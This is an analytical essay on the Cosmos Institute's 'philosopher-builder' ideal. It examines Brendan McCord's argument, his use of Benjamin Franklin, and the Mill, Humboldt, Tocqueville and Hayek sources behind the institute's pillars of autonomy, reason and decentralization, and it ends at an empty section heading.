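# The Cosmos Institute's "philosopher-builder": the ideal, its philosophical sources and its theory of change

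## The philosopher-builder: origin, definition and argument

The Cosmos Institute is a nonprofit organisation in Austin, Texas, that funds and teaches people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its founder, the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, holds that these people must use philosophy to work out what they are building for before they build. The institute's term for someone who does this is "philosopher-builder". It wants the resulting technology to serve three values it calls its pillars: human autonomy, reason and decentralization.

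### McCord and the founding of the institute

McCord came to philosophy late. The Mercatus Center, a research centre on whose board he sits, says in its profile *Brendan McCord* that he holds degrees from MIT and Harvard Business School, spent 610 days underwater on a submarine, and was founding CEO of two AI startups that sold for $400 million. The profile also calls him the author of the US Defense Department's first AI strategy, though Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls him only "an author" of it.

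He describes the turn in the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, the essay that first set out its position. His second child had just been born and both companies had just sold. He drew up a reading list and read for three or four hours a night once the children were in bed. In a 2026 question-and-answer post for the institute, he added that he had tried one night to write what he believed on a single sheet of paper and could not.

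The essay appeared in early January 2024 and called for a "third way" in the argument over AI. The institute launched in the first week of September, according to Majic Predin's *Bridging Philosophy And AI* (2024). In January McCord was still writing of "philosopher-entrepreneurs". He and Kushal Kansagra devoted an essay to the present term, the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosopher-Builder*, published on 16 July 2025. In the Cosmos Institute's *A Letter, Year End 2025* (2025), he wrote that he had expected it to reach a few hundred sympathetic people, but instead heard from founders who said it put into words what they were already trying to do.

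### The two positions he rejects

McCord calls the first position existential pessimism, the fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may kill us all. He groups three movements under this label. Rationalism grew up around the blogs of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, and values updating probabilities as evidence comes in. McCord thinks this idea of reason is too narrow. Longtermism gives great weight to the distant future, and he faults it for focusing on extinction while neglecting loneliness, propaganda and lost jobs. Effective altruism tries to do the most good per unit of effort, and he thinks it excludes the question of which ends are worth pursuing from rational debate. He regards the three together as the established philosophy of AI, and estimated their funding at $883 million over ten years, a figure he later raised to about $1.5 billion. When he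 launched the Cosmos Institute, he also said that pausing AI would be impossible in an open society and unwise even if possible.

Accelerationism takes the opposite view, that growth and technological progress are the proper ends of human life. McCord is more sympathetic to it, and shares its gratitude for markets and science and its belief that the future is open. But he objects to both versions of it. Some accelerationists see AI as the next stage of a natural process of optimization, which he argues would make people bystanders. Others, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, see AI as a tool, but McCord replies that someone then has to say what the tool is for, which is the philosophical question they had hoped to avoid.

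People who hold the first position would not recognise themselves in McCord's account. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay protested that many of the people who started AI safety were techno-utopians. McCord partly concedes this in the essay, writing that rationalism tends towards a vision of humans transcending suffering and death. "Pessimism" therefore describes their forecast about one technology better than their general outlook. The same reader objected to the reasoning McCord attributes to effective altruists, in which a tiny probability of doom multiplied by an infinite loss yields an infinite loss, so that preventing doom outranks everything else. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten can be alarmed without assuming an infinite loss. McCord treats comparing amounts of suffering as an unexamined intuition, but a second reader defended it as ordinary triage when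 resources are short.

Any such map risks lumping different views together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether another composite label for Silicon Valley's beliefs is informative. McCord has changed his own map at least once. He counted four camps, adding regulators and techno-authoritarians, on a podcast episode that Lonsdale describes in *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*. But McCord's argument doesn't depend on the map being right, because someone who fears extinction from AI can still want to know what an AI that kills nobody should be for.

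### Who counts as a philosopher-builder

McCord and Kansagra describe the philosopher-builder as someone who starts from "explicit moral commitments, constantly examined and refined" and then builds them into something practical. A builder who cares about autonomy would design an AI assistant to help users reflect and choose, and would not judge it by how long people use it. The same builder might make tutoring software that raises test scores quickly in order to free up time for deeper inquiry.

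An ordinary founder also has ends, but has usually absorbed them without examining them. In the Big Think video *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*, McCord sorts the technologists he meets into those absorbed in puzzles, as he once was; reductionists who want morality to be computable; and dismissers who see nothing to learn from old books. The academic ethicist examines ends but, in the 2025 essay's rather unkind description, never ships anything. The compliance officer follows a standard someone else wrote. McCord and Kansagra have in mind the ESG scorecard, which rates a company's environmental, social and governance record, and they think submitting to it makes the builder an instrument of another person's agenda.

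A philosopher-builder is someone who carries first principles into the work, whatever their temperament. Harry Law, a researcher at the institute, made this point in Form Ventures' *Why "philosopher builders" are crucial in the AI era*, contrasting this definition with venture investors' search for obsessive or resilient people. McCord imagines many philosopher-builders at once, each knowing a small part of the truth, rather than philosopher-kings, Plato's rulers who know the truth and govern by it.

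It is less clear how demanding the standard is. The 2025 year-end letter reported that the institute had backed eight philosopher-builders in starting companies. But according to the Cosmos Institute's *What will you build for?*, by early March 2026 McCord had told 120 guests at the institute's first symposium that nobody in the room, or in the world, was a philosopher-builder yet. By that stricter standard there are no living examples to study, so the ideal relies heavily on the example of Benjamin Franklin.

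### The argument, premise by premise

The 2025 essay runs quickly. Spelled out, its argument has four steps:

1. Every technical objective carries a moral one inside it.
2. Builders who do not examine that moral objective inherit it from customers, peers and the habits of their field.
3. AI shapes how people think and can do their thinking for them, so an inherited answer is no longer good enough.
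4. Therefore builders must do philosophy.

The example for the first step is preference scores. Engineers commonly train a chatbot by showing people pairs of answers, recording which one they prefer, and adjusting the model until its answers score well. McCord and Kansagra say that whoever does this is treating people's immediate wants as what is truly good for them. That overstates what engineers believe, because plenty of them use ratings as a stand-in they know to be imperfect. But the claim is true of the product, because the model will lean towards whatever pleases raters in the moment, regardless of what its makers think.

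The second step, that something else will choose the end if the builder doesn't, is close to a truism. The suggestion that an inherited answer is a bad one is more doubtful. In the Oxford podcast *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025), McCord recommends that technologists start by reading Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no planner can gather it. On Hayek's view, a builder who follows customers draws on more knowledge than any one person has. McCord needs a reason to think that this fails for AI in particular.

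So the argument depends mostly on its third step, as the essay all but concedes when it says that abdication "works when designing a sign-up flow". Newspapers, schools and search engines also shape thought, but according to the essay, AI differs because people can hand it the thinking itself. McCord told Green that AI systems mediate a fifth of waking life. He gave no source for the figure, and scale alone would not settle the matter anyway. He has to establish two empirical claims, that handing over judgement damages it and that builders who reflect would build something less damaging.

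There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth. Even if somebody must examine the ends of AI, it doesn't follow that the builder must. McCord's answer in the 2026 Cosmos Institute post is partly a criticism of regulation, which he thinks is a poor tool for most of these concerns. He says the EU's AI Act created a compliance barrier that only the largest firms can cross while doing almost nothing about the risks. Even if he is right about the Act, one bad law is weak support for a claim about regulation in general. He gives a better reason in the 2025 letter, which says that principles such as autonomy do not map neatly onto design choices and that building well takes judgement learned in practice. Many of the choices that matter are small, and builders settle them in code long before an outsider could review them.

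That is a good argument for involving philosophy, but it doesn't show that one person must be both philosopher and engineer. The institute's own Oxford laboratory pairs philosophers with AI practitioners. Others would use AI to supply the philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that builds and criticises philosophical arguments so that decision-makers can have "philosophy on demand". McCord would presumably reply that a builder who gets the answer this way has outsourced the judgement at issue. But that reply needs a premise beyond the four above, that thinking for oneself is valuable. The argument also assumes that philosophical reflection improves the answer. In the "third way" essay McCord allows that philosophy may never get beyond a clear statement of its fundamental questions, and a builder with clear questions can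 still have no idea which product to make.

### Benjamin Franklin

The institute takes Franklin as its model because he invented things, drew up a list of virtues to live by, and founded institutions that, according to McCord and Kansagra, put his convictions into practice. Readers can check this account against his *Autobiography* and the 1789 codicil to his will.

The essay's account of the Junto is largely accurate. Franklin formed this club for mutual improvement in 1727, and its members met on Friday evenings to debate morals, politics and natural philosophy. The subscription library grew out of the same circle. McCord and Kansagra say he founded it to break a monopoly on learning held by clergy and aristocrats. Franklin's plainer explanation was that there was no good bookshop south of Boston, readers were few, and most of his friends were poor. He found fifty subscribers, mainly young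 tradesmen, who paid forty shillings down and ten a year. McCord's phrase for it in the Big Think video, "the first public library system", is even less precise. Franklin later boasted that such libraries had made common tradesmen and farmers as intelligent as most gentlemen elsewhere, so his own account supports the essay's claim about the effect.

The essay's account of the printers is even less accurate. In the essay, Franklin gives printers across the colonies equipment and exclusive content in exchange for editorial independence. By his own account, he sent a journeyman to Charleston with a press and type, paid a third of the costs and took a third of the profits, then repeated the arrangement elsewhere. After six years, most of these partners could buy the type and carry on alone. The network may well have helped dissenting pamphlets circulate, but its terms were commercial, which if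 anything makes it a better example of doing well by doing good than the essay's version.

Franklin's codicil left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia and ordered them to start lending it at once, at five per cent, to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. The towns had to wait a century only before spending part of the accumulated fund on public works. The reason he gave was that two friends had once lent him the money to set up in business. The essay says instead that nobody could touch the £2,000 for a hundred years, and that Franklin was betting later generations would be wiser. He did plan for the fund to run for two hundred years, but the bet on later generations is the essay's addition.

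McCord also credits Franklin in the video with putting the ideas of Locke, Montesquieu and Adam Smith into the US Constitution. Franklin was a delegate to the 1787 convention, but he favoured a single legislative chamber, and James Madison's notes show that the delegates chose two almost without debate. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay argued that republican government owes more to a long process of adjustment than to any one founder. Franklin plainly did think and build, but in several of these cases a practical need or a business opportunity seems to have come first, with the philosophy alongside it or later.

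### Can such products be profitable and good?

McCord and Kansagra promise that philosopher-builders can make products that are both, and offer three examples. Notion, a notes and documents app, helps users organise their thoughts instead of maximising their time in the app. Substack, a newsletter platform, lets writers own their subscriber lists and take them when they leave. The Bloomberg terminal, a data system for financial traders, has a crowded screen that would fail modern design tests but suits people making fast, high-stakes decisions.

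Notion, Bloomberg and Substack were already successful when they were chosen as examples. The essay names no company that held similar convictions and failed, and none that prospered without any, so the examples don't show whether such convictions make success more likely. It also cites no founder's statement or early design document to show that a philosophy came first. The companies' business models explain the examples equally well. Notion and Bloomberg sell subscriptions, and Substack takes a cut of what readers pay writers. A company whose users pay has less reason to maximize the time they spend on its product, whatever its founders believe. Choosing to charge users could itself be a philosophical decision, but that would need evidence.

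Law's examples in the Form Ventures interview are LinkedIn, Stripe and Ethereum. The first two have the same weakness, and LinkedIn even sells advertising. Ethereum, a blockchain platform that runs programs, is the best case either man offers because the order of events is on record. As McCord told Green, Vitalik Buterin led with a white paper, and talented people worked on Ethereum for free because the idea attracted them. So an idea can attract workers before there is a product, though the example doesn't show whether the product then did people good. Bi explains in *Introducing Cosmos* that a sister company, Cosmos Holdings, incubates and invests in philosophically driven startups, so people around the institute stand to gain if investors find the claim persuasive.

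Readers have objected that self-interest will win. One called it idealistic to expect business owners to put human flourishing ahead of their own interests. Another noted that the better-grounded product may lose to its rivals, as Betamax lost to VHS. After the symposium, a founder with a decade in startups wrote that philosophical justifications tend to come after the fact, since only the survivors are asked for theirs. McCord and Kansagra answer that moral clarity opens up markets. That is plausible where buyers, such as traders, can tell a good product from a bad one and pay for the difference. It is much less plausible for products that people enjoy because they spare them the effort of thinking, and AI assistants can easily be such products. In its symposium notes, the institute lists as unresolved the question of how to put autonomy first while using capital markets to reach hundreds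 of millions of people.

A subscriber named Eugene Yiga raised a different objection with McCord in 2026, that the ideal appeals to people "already inside the tent", who know their Mill and their Heidegger. McCord answered that the depth is deliberate and that he wants it to put some people off, because those who do the reading are the most likely to build something different. He conceded that his early writing had relied on jargon. He also said that the real outsiders are capable builders who were never given the books, and that he had once been one of them. His reply is coherent if the aim is to recruit a few hundred builders and not to reach the public. But it makes the first objection harder to answer, because a small group chosen for its seriousness then has to compete with everyone else.

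### The 2026 restatement

As late as spring 2026, the Cosmos Institute's posts ended by defining philosopher-builders as "technologists building AI for human flourishing". By late August, its website defined them as "people who turn conviction about human goods into institutions". The shift toward institutions was under way by June, when the institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* opened with the institutions of a free society and how AI is changing them. The older phrase "Building AI for human flourishing" still appears at the bottom of the front page of the institute's newsletter.

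The new definition suits Franklin better, since his library and his club were not technologies. The Cosmos Institute also describes him more carefully on its home page now, saying that he "seeded" a network of printers and not mentioning what they gave in return. The definition suits the 2025 argument less well, because that argument began from the moral content of technical objectives, and a person who founds a school or a newspaper may never set a technical objective. The 2025 essay also required philosopher-builders to examine their commitments constantly, whereas the 2026 definition requires only conviction, so a zealot who has never questioned a belief could meet it by founding something.

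## Human autonomy and the fear that AI will decide for people

McCord bases his case for philosopher-builders on two claims: that thinking for oneself is valuable, and that people who hand their judgement to AI lose some of it. He defends both under the pillar of human autonomy.

### What the institute means by autonomy

At its launch, the Cosmos Institute described autonomy as having an external and an internal side. The external side is freedom from control by others. The institute thought top-down schemes for governing AI threatened this freedom, whether their backers feared for safety, wanted a particular kind of fairness or wanted power. The internal side is the freedom to develop and use one's own abilities, which convenience can wear away without coercion.

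The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* gives a fuller definition of autonomy, as a "cultivated capacity to deliberate well about how to live", to learn from experience and to act on one's own judgement, among people who recognise the same capacity in each other. This is a more demanding definition than philosophers usually give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and don't come from manipulation. The institute adds that the person must deliberate well, which makes autonomy a skill that people have to different degrees and can improve with practice.

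So autonomy requires judgement. Someone who follows every whim is free from control but hasn't exercised any. Getting what one wants doesn't amount to autonomy either, as McCord argues in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. He is responding to Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, who proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that correct for a person's biases and steer her towards what she would pick if she were well informed, while leaving every option open. McCord imagines a woman who uses one and ends up with a better car than she would have found herself. If she never weighed the trade-offs or asked what mattered to her, she has had no practice in judging. McCord calls the capacity to get what one wants "agency", and argues that AI can increase it while eroding autonomy.

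On this view, people can be autonomous without deciding everything alone. The Cosmos Institute's *On Western Dynamism* describes individuals as choosing their own idea of a good life but working out their autonomy with others. Cavalli, who collaborates with the institute, goes further in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* and calls absolute self-sovereignty a fantasy.

### Mill, Humboldt, Aristotle and Tocqueville

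The idea that judgement grows with use comes mainly from John Stuart Mill. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people who let the world choose their plan of life need only an ape-like ability to imitate, while those who choose for themselves must observe, foresee, discriminate between options and hold to their decision. Mill concedes that people who never choose for themselves might still be guided along a good path and kept out of harm, but he asks what they would be worth as human beings.

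Mill also makes a simpler argument, that each person knows his own circumstances best. Sunstein relies on this argument and concludes that the case for leaving people alone weakens once an AI knows them better than they know themselves. McCord answers in the same Cosmos Institute essay that people get better at choosing by making choices, regardless of how the particular choice turns out. That seems to be the right reading of chapter 3, since Mill's concession about the good path would make little sense if he cared only about information.

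Mill took the epigraph of *On Liberty* from Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian philosopher who wrote *The Limits of State Action* in the early 1790s. Humboldt thought the purpose of human life was to develop one's powers as fully as possible, and that this required freedom and a variety of situations. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career*, McCord applies this idea to work, through which people discover and fulfill their potential. Humboldt's own target, as his title suggests, was the state. He feared officials who look after people so thoroughly that they stop exerting themselves. It is McCord who extends this fear to software, presenting Humboldt as issuing a warning while mechanization began to reshape society.

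McCord notes that about 80% of free workers in early America were self-employed, compared with about 10% of Americans now, and wonders whether the change made Americans less inclined to direct themselves. Perhaps it did, but Americans kept governing themselves and extended the vote to far more people during the two centuries in which most of them came to work for someone else. A society can evidently stay free even after its people lose much of their self-direction at work.

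The Cosmos Institute draws on Aristotle's account of habit. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. The institute also takes from him the idea of practical wisdom, which people acquire by facing real situations, weighing alternatives and living with what follows. But his views fit the institute's position less easily than it acknowledges. In book 3 he says that people deliberate about what promotes their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Scholars disagree about how strictly to take this, since working out what a good life consists of also seems to involve deliberation. Still, Aristotle thought that a person's ends come largely from upbringing and habit, and he wanted much of that training to come from the law.

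In *Tool or Tyrant*, a talk he gave at the site of Aristotle's school, McCord says that liberalism has to correct Aristotle on the law, since markets that imposed no shared purpose produced modern medicine and a great deal of leisure. He adds that Aristotle also corrects liberalism, with an account of what they are for.

The political fear comes from Alexis de Tocqueville. In the fourth part of the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagines a government that is mild, attentive to detail and far-seeing. It looks after its citizens' pleasures, spares them the trouble of thinking and keeps them in permanent childhood, though they still vote. McCord calls this soft despotism and thinks it may be the defining threat of this century.

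Tocqueville's remedy was for people to learn "the art of being free" by governing themselves and by joining others to do what none could do alone, as a Hoover Institution discussion of nudging explains. He also valued the procedures that slow a democracy down. The Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* gives the example of a jury, which has to deliberate before anyone punishes the accused, giving people time to ask whether they want the right thing.

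The four don't share one theory. Mill and Humboldt want less interference from custom and the state so that individuals can form themselves. Aristotle thinks good laws do much to form people, and Tocqueville thinks people learn freedom together. An AI system that helps someone reflect alone would satisfy Mill more than it would Tocqueville. Tocqueville was also describing a single government with no rival, whereas several companies sell AI assistants and anyone can cancel. His warning would apply to AI only if people lost the ability or the desire to leave.

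### The Claude boys and "autocomplete for life"

McCord thinks they could lose both. He told Green that love, family, creative work and wisdom can't be handed to anyone. People have to pursue them, get hurt and learn. In his view, the capacity to direct oneself therefore gives many other goods their meaning, and it weakens with disuse. Thinking is hard, and he expects people to use AI to avoid it.

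McCord's example is the "Claude boys", named after the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. A joke post on X in late 2024 described high-school students who "live by the Claude and die by the Claude" and constantly ask it what to do. In the Cosmos Institute essay *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* (August 2025), McCord recounts that hundreds of people then took up the identity online and some built websites for it. That autumn he called them a canary in the coal mine and said people had "genuinely adopted" the persona. The essay had said more carefully that they "performed" it, since people can perform a joke about dependence without being dependent. McCord cites no count of how many did what Claude told them.

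It works better as an illustration. McCord describes a user who first asks AI about breakfast, then about what a friend's remark meant and how to reply, and finally just asks to be told what to do. He says that he doesn't much mind being a bad navigator, but that losing the ability to deliberate about his ends would threaten his chance of living well.

Navigation and judgement are both skills that fade, but one reason to treat them differently is that a person may not notice losing her judgement. A driver whose map app fails knows she is lost, while someone who can no longer judge her ends lacks the judgement she would need to notice. McCord describes something close to this in his reply to Sunstein, calling it "constitutional drift". The Choice Engine has to distinguish biases from real preferences. When the user accepts its advice, her later preferences partly reflect the choices it steered.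 After enough rounds, its recommendations match her preferences partly because it helped shape them. The better the engine chooses compared with her, the more sensible it is for her to defer, and the less practice she gets.

He calls the end result "autocomplete for life". *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) credits him with the phrase and cites a podcast from December 2024, but the institute had used it in its launch post three months earlier. The post used it under the pillar of reason to mean settling for easy answers instead of looking for the truth. The talk on Humboldt uses it much more broadly, to describe AI going from suggesting the next word to suggesting the next career move and the next purpose.

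The Cosmos Institute essay on algorithmic mediation shows how to reach McCord's figure of a fifth of waking life. People spend about five hours a day on social media, streaming video and music, and the essay assumes that recommendation systems steer two-thirds of that time, or a little over three of sixteen waking hours. Those hours go on feeds and playlists, so the figure shows how much AI picks people's entertainment but gives almost no evidence of how many people let it pick their purposes.

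McCord expects societies to suffer as well as individuals, because free government and science both need people who can judge for themselves. He takes from Adam Smith the idea that people who don't develop morally end up either needing bureaucrats to tell them what to do or exploiting each other. If millions follow the same decision rule, fewer of them try anything different, and everyone learns less. He also expects the harm to be uneven. People who already have strong habits of deliberation will use AI as a tool, while people who never formed those habits will let it judge for them, so parenting and schooling will determine who stays self-governing. That last prediction is plausible, and it suggests that the problem can't be left for people to solve once they are adults.

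### What the studies measure

This argument depends on the claim that people's judgement weakens when AI does the work for them. McCord says there is early evidence for this, and cites three studies from 2025.

By his account, Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams they took without it. The field experiment involved nearly a thousand students in mathematics classes and compared ChatGPT users with students who had no AI. It is good evidence that AI help can improve students' work while harming their learning. Bastani and colleagues also tried a version that gave hints instead of answers, and most of the harm disappeared. This supports McCord's argument, which depends on better design doing less damage. It gives less support to the philosopher-builder ideal, because knowing how pupils learn mathematics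 seems to have been enough to design the hint version.

Becker and colleagues studied sixteen experienced software developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each task. The developers were 19% slower with the tools. McCord writes that they believed they were 24% faster, but that was their forecast beforehand. Afterwards they estimated 20%, which is still far from the measured slowdown. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is no guide to current ones. The more lasting finding is that skilled people misjudged how the tools affected their speed. The third study McCord cites, by Fernandes and colleagues, similarly found that people who knew more about AI were less accurate in judging their own AI-assisted performance. This correlation can't show that using AI caused the misjudgement.

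These studies measure school mathematics, programming and self-assessment, but not deliberation about ends. A student who can't solve an equation without ChatGPT may still be able to decide whether to become a nurse. A proper test would randomly encourage some people to take their personal dilemmas to an AI for a year, then compare how they and a control group handled a new dilemma unaided. Until someone runs a test like this, Mill's comparison of judgment to a muscle remains an analogy with some support from studies of related skills.

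### Should people defer to a better judge?

Even if the muscle analogy is right, letting the muscle weaken might be worthwhile if AI chose better. McCord takes this possibility seriously and sets out the case for deference in his August 2025 essay for the Cosmos Institute. Engineers, forecasters and insurers already do better by trusting base rates over hunches. People have moral intuitions that evolved for small tribes, and they care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones. They fail to coordinate on climate change and pandemics. They also fail to satisfy their own preferences, since they eat and drink too much and fall for the wrong people. An AI that did better on all these counts would seem to have a claim to people's obedience.

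He attributes the view especially to effective altruists. But the line he quotes from one of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, is about how little anyone knows about the best possible futures, and doesn't mention deferring to AI.

His main reply is that a life is something a person does, so she doesn't develop if perfect results come to her without the work. He adds that some goods can't be measured on a common scale, and that loyalty to a friend stops being loyalty if a system calculates it for you. He also notes that Smith, Kant and Rawls all asked people to take an impartial point of view, but each person did this through her own reasoning rather than receiving a verdict from outside.

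These replies work well against the claim that AI should run people's lives for their own good, but much less well against the rest of the case, which is about other people. If my poor judgement about a pandemic kills strangers, my personal growth doesn't excuse it. Mill's defence of liberty doesn't help here, because it applies to matters that mainly concern oneself and lets society step in where others get hurt. McCord also argues that if people know so little about the best future, they can't be sure that maximizing expected value is the right rule to give a machine, and that user satisfaction doesn't prove a system's success if the system shapes users' preferences. Both points are reasons to be careful about which system to trust, but neither would be decisive against a system that had earned that trust.

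McCord objects to deferring to AI, not to using it as a tool, so the institute's view allows a middle course. Someone who asks an AI for its reasons, checks them and changes her mind is still using her own judgment. But the reasons get harder to check as the AI improves, just as a chess player can follow a grandmaster's explanation only up to a point and then has to decide whether to trust him.

### Doctors, tragic choices and counsel

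A reader of a Cosmos Institute essay on autonomy pointed out that people already trust others for most things, because medicine, technology and much else demand expertise that no one person has. If people learn autonomy by practising it, they can practise in only a few areas, and the reader asked whether that is enough.

The Cosmos Institute essay on algorithmic mediation offers a partial answer. It sorts technologies by whether they extend human judgement, arrange its options, imitate it or replace it. Even replacement needn't be total. Autopilot flies the aircraft, but pilots still know how to fly, and people still write the rules. By McCord's own argument, every technical objective carries a moral one, so people who delegate means will always delegate some ends too. A map app that picks the fastest route, for example, already puts speed ahead of the view. McCord's navigation point, like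 the idea that patients leave the means to the doctor and keep the ends, therefore separates the two too neatly. People can still review the objective from time to time and change it. McCord similarly recommends that designers sometimes sketch by hand and that physicians sometimes work through a diagnosis without AI prompts.

Another reader, commenting on McCord's reply to Sunstein for the Cosmos Institute, suggested deliberately choosing which parts of life to delegate. That choice would itself be an exercise of autonomy, though the reader worried it could be a slippery slope.

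McCord accepts that people who choose for themselves will sometimes choose terribly. He told Green that some people in a free society will take tragic paths, and that one can cushion the fall but can't prevent every such choice without an unacceptable level of paternalism. In the Claude boys essay he goes further and treats the freedom to choose badly as part of what gives choice its meaning. But learning from mistakes only helps people who survive them. A reader of the Cosmos Institute asked about a family that locks the liquor cabinet against an alcoholic relative, and about a chatbot that talks someone out of violence. Mill himself would let an officer seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. McCord needs a rule for deciding such cases, because calling some paternalism "unacceptable" doesn't establish which interventions are justified.

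The last difficulty comes from Tocqueville. Ballingall, a political scientist at the University of Maine, argues that Tocqueville championed liberty but also thought democratic societies have a special need for moral authority. On this reading, the freedom to decide how to live destroys itself unless people are also inclined to look outside themselves for counsel. Tocqueville supports this in the second volume of *Democracy in America*, where he writes that nobody can check every belief for himself and that taking some on trust is a healthy kind of servitude. If so, a person who asks Claude how to live may be seeking counsel as free people have always sought it from priests and parents.

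McCord has more sympathy for this than his talk of self-authorship suggests. In *Tool or Tyrant*, he praises the traditions that cities build up over generations to manage how their tools affect them. So he can accept counsel, but he must explain what makes some of it bad. Tocqueville offers a test in his passage on mild despotism, where he contrasts a parent's authority, which prepares a child for adulthood, with the power he feared, which keeps people in childhood. An AI adviser passes this test if its users need it less after a year, but that conflicts with the company's interest in having them renew.

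## Reason, decentralization and whether the pillars need a fuller account of the good

People who judge for themselves can still all judge badly. The institute relies on its other two pillars to deal with this problem. Reason, which its later texts call truth-seeking, concerns how people find and correct their errors, while decentralization concerns who gets to decide.

### Mill on free discussion

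In chapter 2 of *On Liberty*, Mill argues against silencing any opinion, even one that nearly everybody rejects. The opinion may be true, and whoever silences it assumes he can't be wrong. It may be false and still contain a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice. *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* (Blasi 2024) quotes Mill's own summary, in which Mill divides this last point in two: people forget the reasons for the belief, and then the belief loses its meaning and its effect on how they live.

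All this rests on Mill's view that human judgement is valuable only because people can correct it. The Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* uses Mill's campaign for women's suffrage as its example. In 1867 he proposed replacing "man" with "person" in the Reform Bill. He lost, but his opponents had to defend in public what they had taken for granted. British women then waited about fifty years for the vote, so the example also shows how slowly discussion can work. The institute says that false beliefs tend to collapse in the end, though some last for centuries. That claim would be hard to disprove because it allows so much time for a false belief to collapse.

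The institute concludes that a truth-seeking AI system should help users seek the truth themselves, by showing them where people disagree and helping them test the arguments. Giving correct answers isn't enough. The institute contrasts automated content moderation, where a user can appeal a verdict but can't contest the policy behind it, with Community Notes on X. There, users write corrections to posts, and a note becomes more visible when people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. The institute admits that notes can arrive late or never, and that the search for common ground may push out unusual opinions, which are the ones Mill most wanted to protect.

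Some of Mill's arguments apply to chatbots better than others. A chatbot that gives one answer doesn't silence anyone, since the opposing books and people are still there. His worry about dogma applies better, because millions of users could get the same answer and never hear the objections. But Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them. The institute agrees with him, which is awkward, because a chatbot arguing the other side on request is the devil's advocate that Mill thought second best. Some questions also don't have two sides worth hearing. Mill gave mathematics as an example, and another is how much paracetamol a parent should give a child.

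Mill wrote for a world of newspapers and public meetings. Blasi, a law professor at Columbia, asks whether Mill's case still holds in an age of digital persuasion. Online, people can drown out a rival by flooding a platform with messages, and audiences can fill their feeds with what they already believe. The companies that choose what people see favor clicks over accuracy. A demagogue needs to rouse only a tiny fraction of a huge audience. The institute concedes part of this, noting that false claims can circulate openly without effective rebuttal when a platform optimizes for engagement.

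Blasi thinks most of Mill's case survives anyway. Mill gave absolute protection only to reasoned discussion of general questions, so disinformation and harassment never qualified. In Mill's example, anyone may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but not shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Flooding and distraction are harder to exclude, because people can do both with honest opinions. For these, Blasi draws on chapter 3 of *On Liberty* and hopes that audiences will have enough character to resist. McCord can't easily share that hope, since he believes AI is weakening the judgement that resistance requires. If he is right, protecting speakers won't be enough, and the reason pillar depends on the autonomy pillar.

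### Hayek, Tocqueville and order that nobody designed

The ancient Greeks had two words for order. *Taxis* is order that somebody designs, and *kosmos* is order that grows out of many people's actions without anyone planning it, as a language or a market does. The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* argues for *kosmos*, based mainly on Hayek's claim about dispersed knowledge.

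The economist Acemoglu (2023) quotes Hayek's example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economize without needing to know why. No planner has to collect the facts about every mine and factory, and Hayek argues that such facts are never "given" to a single mind.

*AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 Cosmos Institute post, argues that central planning is impossible however much computing power the planner has. Some Soviet planners thought a big enough computer would make it work, and the post describes Victor Glushkov's 1962 proposal for a national computer network to allocate resources without market prices. According to the post, much of the knowledge a planner needs was never written down. McCord gives the example of a nurse who senses that a patient is about to crash before the monitor shows it. Competition also creates knowledge, as a race creates the knowledge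 of who is fastest.

It is too strong to say that local knowledge is impossible to centralize. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI can codify local knowledge that used to be tacit and process much more of it, and that both changes affect who should hold control. For example, a model trained on enough recordings of patients might learn to detect what a nurse notices. Hayek's argument is stronger for knowledge that doesn't exist until people try things, such as whether they would like a product that hasn't been invented yet. How much of an economy depends on that kind of knowledge is an empirical question.

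Tocqueville's case for decentralization doesn't depend on whether a planner could know enough. A perfectly informed planner could provide the schools and bridges that he saw American associations build, but people would lose their practice in governing themselves. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* adds another benefit. When a church, a company and a professional body each have authority over only part of a person's life, someone treated badly by one can appeal to another.

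The institute wants many such bodies to constrain AI. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members judge unsafe, and a malpractice insurer could charge more to clinicians who ignore professional norms. The institute follows Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied communities that manage their own fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found that in the arrangements that lasted, the users made the rules and lived with the results. One reader objected that Ostrom's communities wanted to preserve what they governed, whereas taxi drivers have a strong incentive to call a technology unsafe if it will take their jobs. Radiologists could have the same incentive. The institute admits that these bodies can't break up the concentration of power in AI production, where a handful of companies control the strongest models.

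### A danger that needs coordinated restraint

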